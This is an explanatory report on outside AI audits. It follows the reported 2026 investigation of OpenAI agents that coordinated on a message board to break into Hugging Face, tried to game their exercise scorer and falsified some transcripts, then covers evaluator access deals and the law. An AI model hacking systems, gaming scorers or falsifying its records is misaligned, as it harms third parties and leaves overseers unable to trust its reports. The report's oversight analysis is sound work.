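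A full audit after every change would be impractical for an operator that makes several changes a week. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using lightweight monitoring to trigger a deeper investigation. Between full audits, the auditor can rerun a saved set of applications, including pairs that differ only in a protected trait and cases close to the cut-off. If the results differ by more than a margin set in advance, the auditor moves on to a full audit. New graphics processors might require only the rerun. A new model would require a full audit even if the rerun stayed within the margin, because the saved applications were chosen with the old model's weaknesses in mind.

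A change of use leaves no technical trace. If the auditor tested the agent on €8,000 personal loans and the bank then uses it for mortgages, or in a country where people have different kinds of jobs and credit records, every commitment still matches and no monitor raises an alert. But the applications no longer resemble the ones in the audit, so the 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about how the agent treats them. The auditor can learn of the change only from the operator or the people affected, so the audit report should state which uses it covers, and the contract should require the bank to announce any others before they begin.

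## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can read internal records and question staff as well as query the model. Three outside researchers did this at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking exercises and had intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

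*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation's methods and findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

### Seven questions and six days

On 29 July the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

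- Which models took part in the attack?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the hacking exercises themselves contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The day before, METR had published its own list of questions for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR also asked whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. A log of events can't settle these counterfactual and causal questions. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

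The agreement with OpenAI excluded both of those questions, along with the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The period under review ended on 13 July, although agents compromised some of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises and then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all. They asked to speak to the staff who were investigating the incident, and interviewed nine of them in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each set of records:

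| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

The 1.2 million entries made up over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. A transcript is a policy trace that also includes the reasoning the agent wrote before each action. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

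### Checking the records

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. An auditor who reads only the records an operator selected can't tell what the rest contain, so the researchers tested the selection. They drew random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had.

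The researchers repeated the test on the larger set with 100 random messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, and failed to trace one. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the messages. With one failure in 100, the true share of untraced messages could plausibly be almost 5%, so "well over" slightly overstates the result. The test is still a good model for other audits, because it checks one set of records against another that the operator didn't select in the same way.

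The agents had also falsified some of the transcripts, a problem an auditor of a credit scorecard would never face. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the record of some action or its result was false. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They learned of the successful falsifications only on the third visit, so a report written after the planned two days would have missed them.

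The researchers also had to reconstruct part of the order of events, because the transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run. They found moments when an agent had seen a clock and spaced the steps between those moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 60 steps later, 10:30, they assigned 10:10 to the twentieth step after the first reading. To check this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and known times tend to cluster, which makes the test easier than the real task. Claims about which agent had an idea first are therefore less certain than claims about what the agents did.

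### AI agents as readers

Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, reading them at normal speed would have taken one person more than 30 working years. The researchers had agents based on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving humans. The model listed relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, and wrote summaries. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

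The agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. One left out a large amount of data from a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The search for falsified records missed some known cases.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. A second copy of the same model is a weak check because it may share the first one's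 bias.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a different company's model read a sample of the same transcripts and comparing the results. A person would still need to read some of the cases where the two models agreed.

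Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later remark that the outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The researchers still think they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI agents. Errors in the reading matter more for questions about what the agents wanted than for simple counts, such as how many agents used the board, which ordinary text searches can check.

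### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the exercises, and less by a wish to steal the answers. Part of the evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An analysis agent read their transcripts and tagged every motive it found:

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
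|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags can't show which of the first two motives mattered more, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both. The analysis agent therefore also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The researchers had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might look for records of earlier attempts to copy an answer or to learn how the scorer had treated it.

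The agents' behaviour supports the conclusion better than the percentages do. Before the attack, they had spent days trying to fool the scorer. Many had already concluded that their exercise had no legitimate solution. Many could already produce the answer but thought the scorer might reject it because of how they had got it, although OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. A stolen answer would have been of little use to those agents.

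The written reasoning is also better evidence than an explanation an auditor asks for afterwards, because the agents wrote it while they were deciding. But it is still a self-explanation and can leave out what caused the decision. An agent might write about the scorer but join mainly because hundreds of others had. One agent wrote that it would continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, and did not mention the scorer.

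To separate these influences, an auditor could restart agents in a sealed simulation from the moment before they joined and change one thing at a time. One group would get a full description of the scorer, another would get the answers, and a third would see the board without any messages about the attack. Each group would need many runs, as would a control group with nothing changed. If agents given the description stopped joining, while those given the answers still joined, the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger.

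Wijk and colleagues report no such re-runs. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. According to the company, its own researchers couldn't use it either. The evaluators could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not have applied to the research model. Their account of motive is therefore a plausible but untested interpretation of records. Shutting down a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents counterfactual tests. A company could keep a sealed copy for investigators.

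The records might answer the seventh question without any re-runs. The people who designed the exercises estimate that 30% to 40% of them were impossible to solve in the required way. Wijk and colleagues argue that an impossible exercise pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat, and they observe that the agents that started looking usually had an impossible exercise. Since copies of the same model received different exercises, an auditor can compare them. For example, if 35% of agents had impossible exercises but made up 80% (an invented figure) of those on the board, an impossible exercise would have made an agent about seven times as likely to end up there. Impossible exercises may also have kept agents running for longer, giving them more time to find the board, so the comparison should cover equal running times.

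### Who controlled the report

The researchers could always publish the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report had over 100 word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, which readers would need to understand where the behaviour came from. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the removals it points out.

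These terms were looser than those METR had accepted in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) disclosed then that its post had to be reviewed and approved by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR ran that test through an API, with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without some of the usual safeguards.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They write in the August report that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

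### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

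Anthropic's staff may share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The restriction on architecture may matter for work on a model's internals, since interpreting activations requires some knowledge of how the model's parts fit together.

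Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae, METR may then state publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the passage contained. For example, if METR concludes that a safeguard is weak and Anthropic removes the training details behind that conclusion, METR can still publish the conclusion and add that readers can't see the main evidence for it. Readers then have to decide how far to trust METR.

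The agreement followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. NDTV reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about a risk, so a general exception for trade secrets could cover much of what an evaluator needs to report. Defining the categories of exempt information in advance limits this problem if the categories are narrow.

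METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of removals as METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic can therefore block publication of SecureBio's review, though it can't block METR's.

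In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, leaving much unreviewed. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams and a process developed over decades. His objection is fair if someone treats METR's work as a certificate for the whole company. It is weaker against a report on a specific question, such as whether one safeguard works, provided the report also lists what was not examined. NDTV quotes METR's promise to be open about the scope, access and other limits of its work.

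### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. The four organisations have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
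- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will analyse them during training and help to correct faults.

Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Testers can create the conditions needed to check the second claim, but the third is about what models have already done, so checking it depends on complete logs, which the August investigators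 had to work hard to get.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it, for example that a training run rewarded models for hiding mistakes, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of information that documents tend to leave out.

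OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. An engineer therefore could not raise a concern with them without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

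These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. That is better than a fixed list, but OpenAI still decides on each request and learns whom the assessors want to see.

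Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects more broadly that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside team and can set different terms for each organisation. thezvi more mildly argues that OpenAI made four good choices voluntarily, but that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Apollo, for example, may produce valuable findings on its four claims and still have no way to learn of a problem outside them.

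| Evaluation | Contact with staff | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI answered a written questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI, July–August | Nine researchers, at the evaluators' request | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Staff can share information as with a colleague, except in the excluded categories | No veto; Anthropic can require removals in narrow categories |
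| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, others on request | OpenAI can ask for removal of confidential information; staff remarks need confirmation or other evidence |

METR had asked for more in October, proposing that companies allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access and removals, NDTV reports. It also published a proposal for assessing the alignment of a company's agents, which Mother Jones says aims to establish the worst outcomes the agents could plausibly cause. METR wants evaluators who experiment on unreleased models to have about the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, as an employee who studies similar questions.

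Re-running agents from the July incident under changed conditions would require tools like these. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that its assessment by METR will be less extensive than the proposal.

### Money and independence

METR takes no payment from the companies for independent assessments. It accepts free use of their models, and the August investigation used about $400,000 worth. Its main funding comes from elsewhere, and in August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This avoids the usual worry that auditors may go easy on the clients who pay them.

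Unpaid evaluators can still depend on a company for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an organisation that loses access loses much of its ability to do the work. A fixed term of access would help, as would a rule that the company can't end the arrangement early because of a finding.

Unlike the other evaluators, Accenture is a large commercial consultancy. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic's own conditions require evaluators of its most advanced models to be financially and operationally independent of the company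 they evaluate. A joint investment of this size is hard to reconcile with that condition, regardless of who pays for a particular assessment. Accenture should therefore disclose in its evaluations how much of the investment comes from Anthropic and what other business the two companies do together.

When Anthropic announced the partnership in September, it said embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's". In October it said that all its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

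ITPro reports that Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. If Goodfire helps to correct a model during training and later reports on how well that model behaves, it is partly judging its own work. Financial auditors face the same conflict when they advise a client on the accounts they will audit. OpenAI could avoid this conflict by having another assessor test the models that Goodfire helped to correct.

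### What the law can compel

In 2026, the evaluators received only what the companies agreed to give them. In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes large language models, without the provider's consent. It can do this if the documents it has requested don't show whether the provider complies with the Act, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

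Unlike METR, experts whom the Commission appoints wouldn't depend on the company for their place. But Article 92 covers access to the model and doesn't mention employee interviews or an office on the premises. It might also not have covered most of the July incident, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. OpenAI could argue that this exception applies to its internal research model, though not to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

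Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315, and California in two 2025 bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers a defence against some claims for injury or damage. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require anyone who carries out audits under state law to register with a state agency, and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither California bill would by itself give an auditor access to a company that refuses it.

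A lawsuit can force disclosure after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath without OpenAI approving which ones. But a court case can take years, and a settlement may keep much of the evidence from the public.

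The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, gives nobody such powers. It commits the companies to independent reviews, and OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November programme. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Signatories can still choose their reviewers, decide which employees the reviewers meet, and end the arrangement when the contract runs out.
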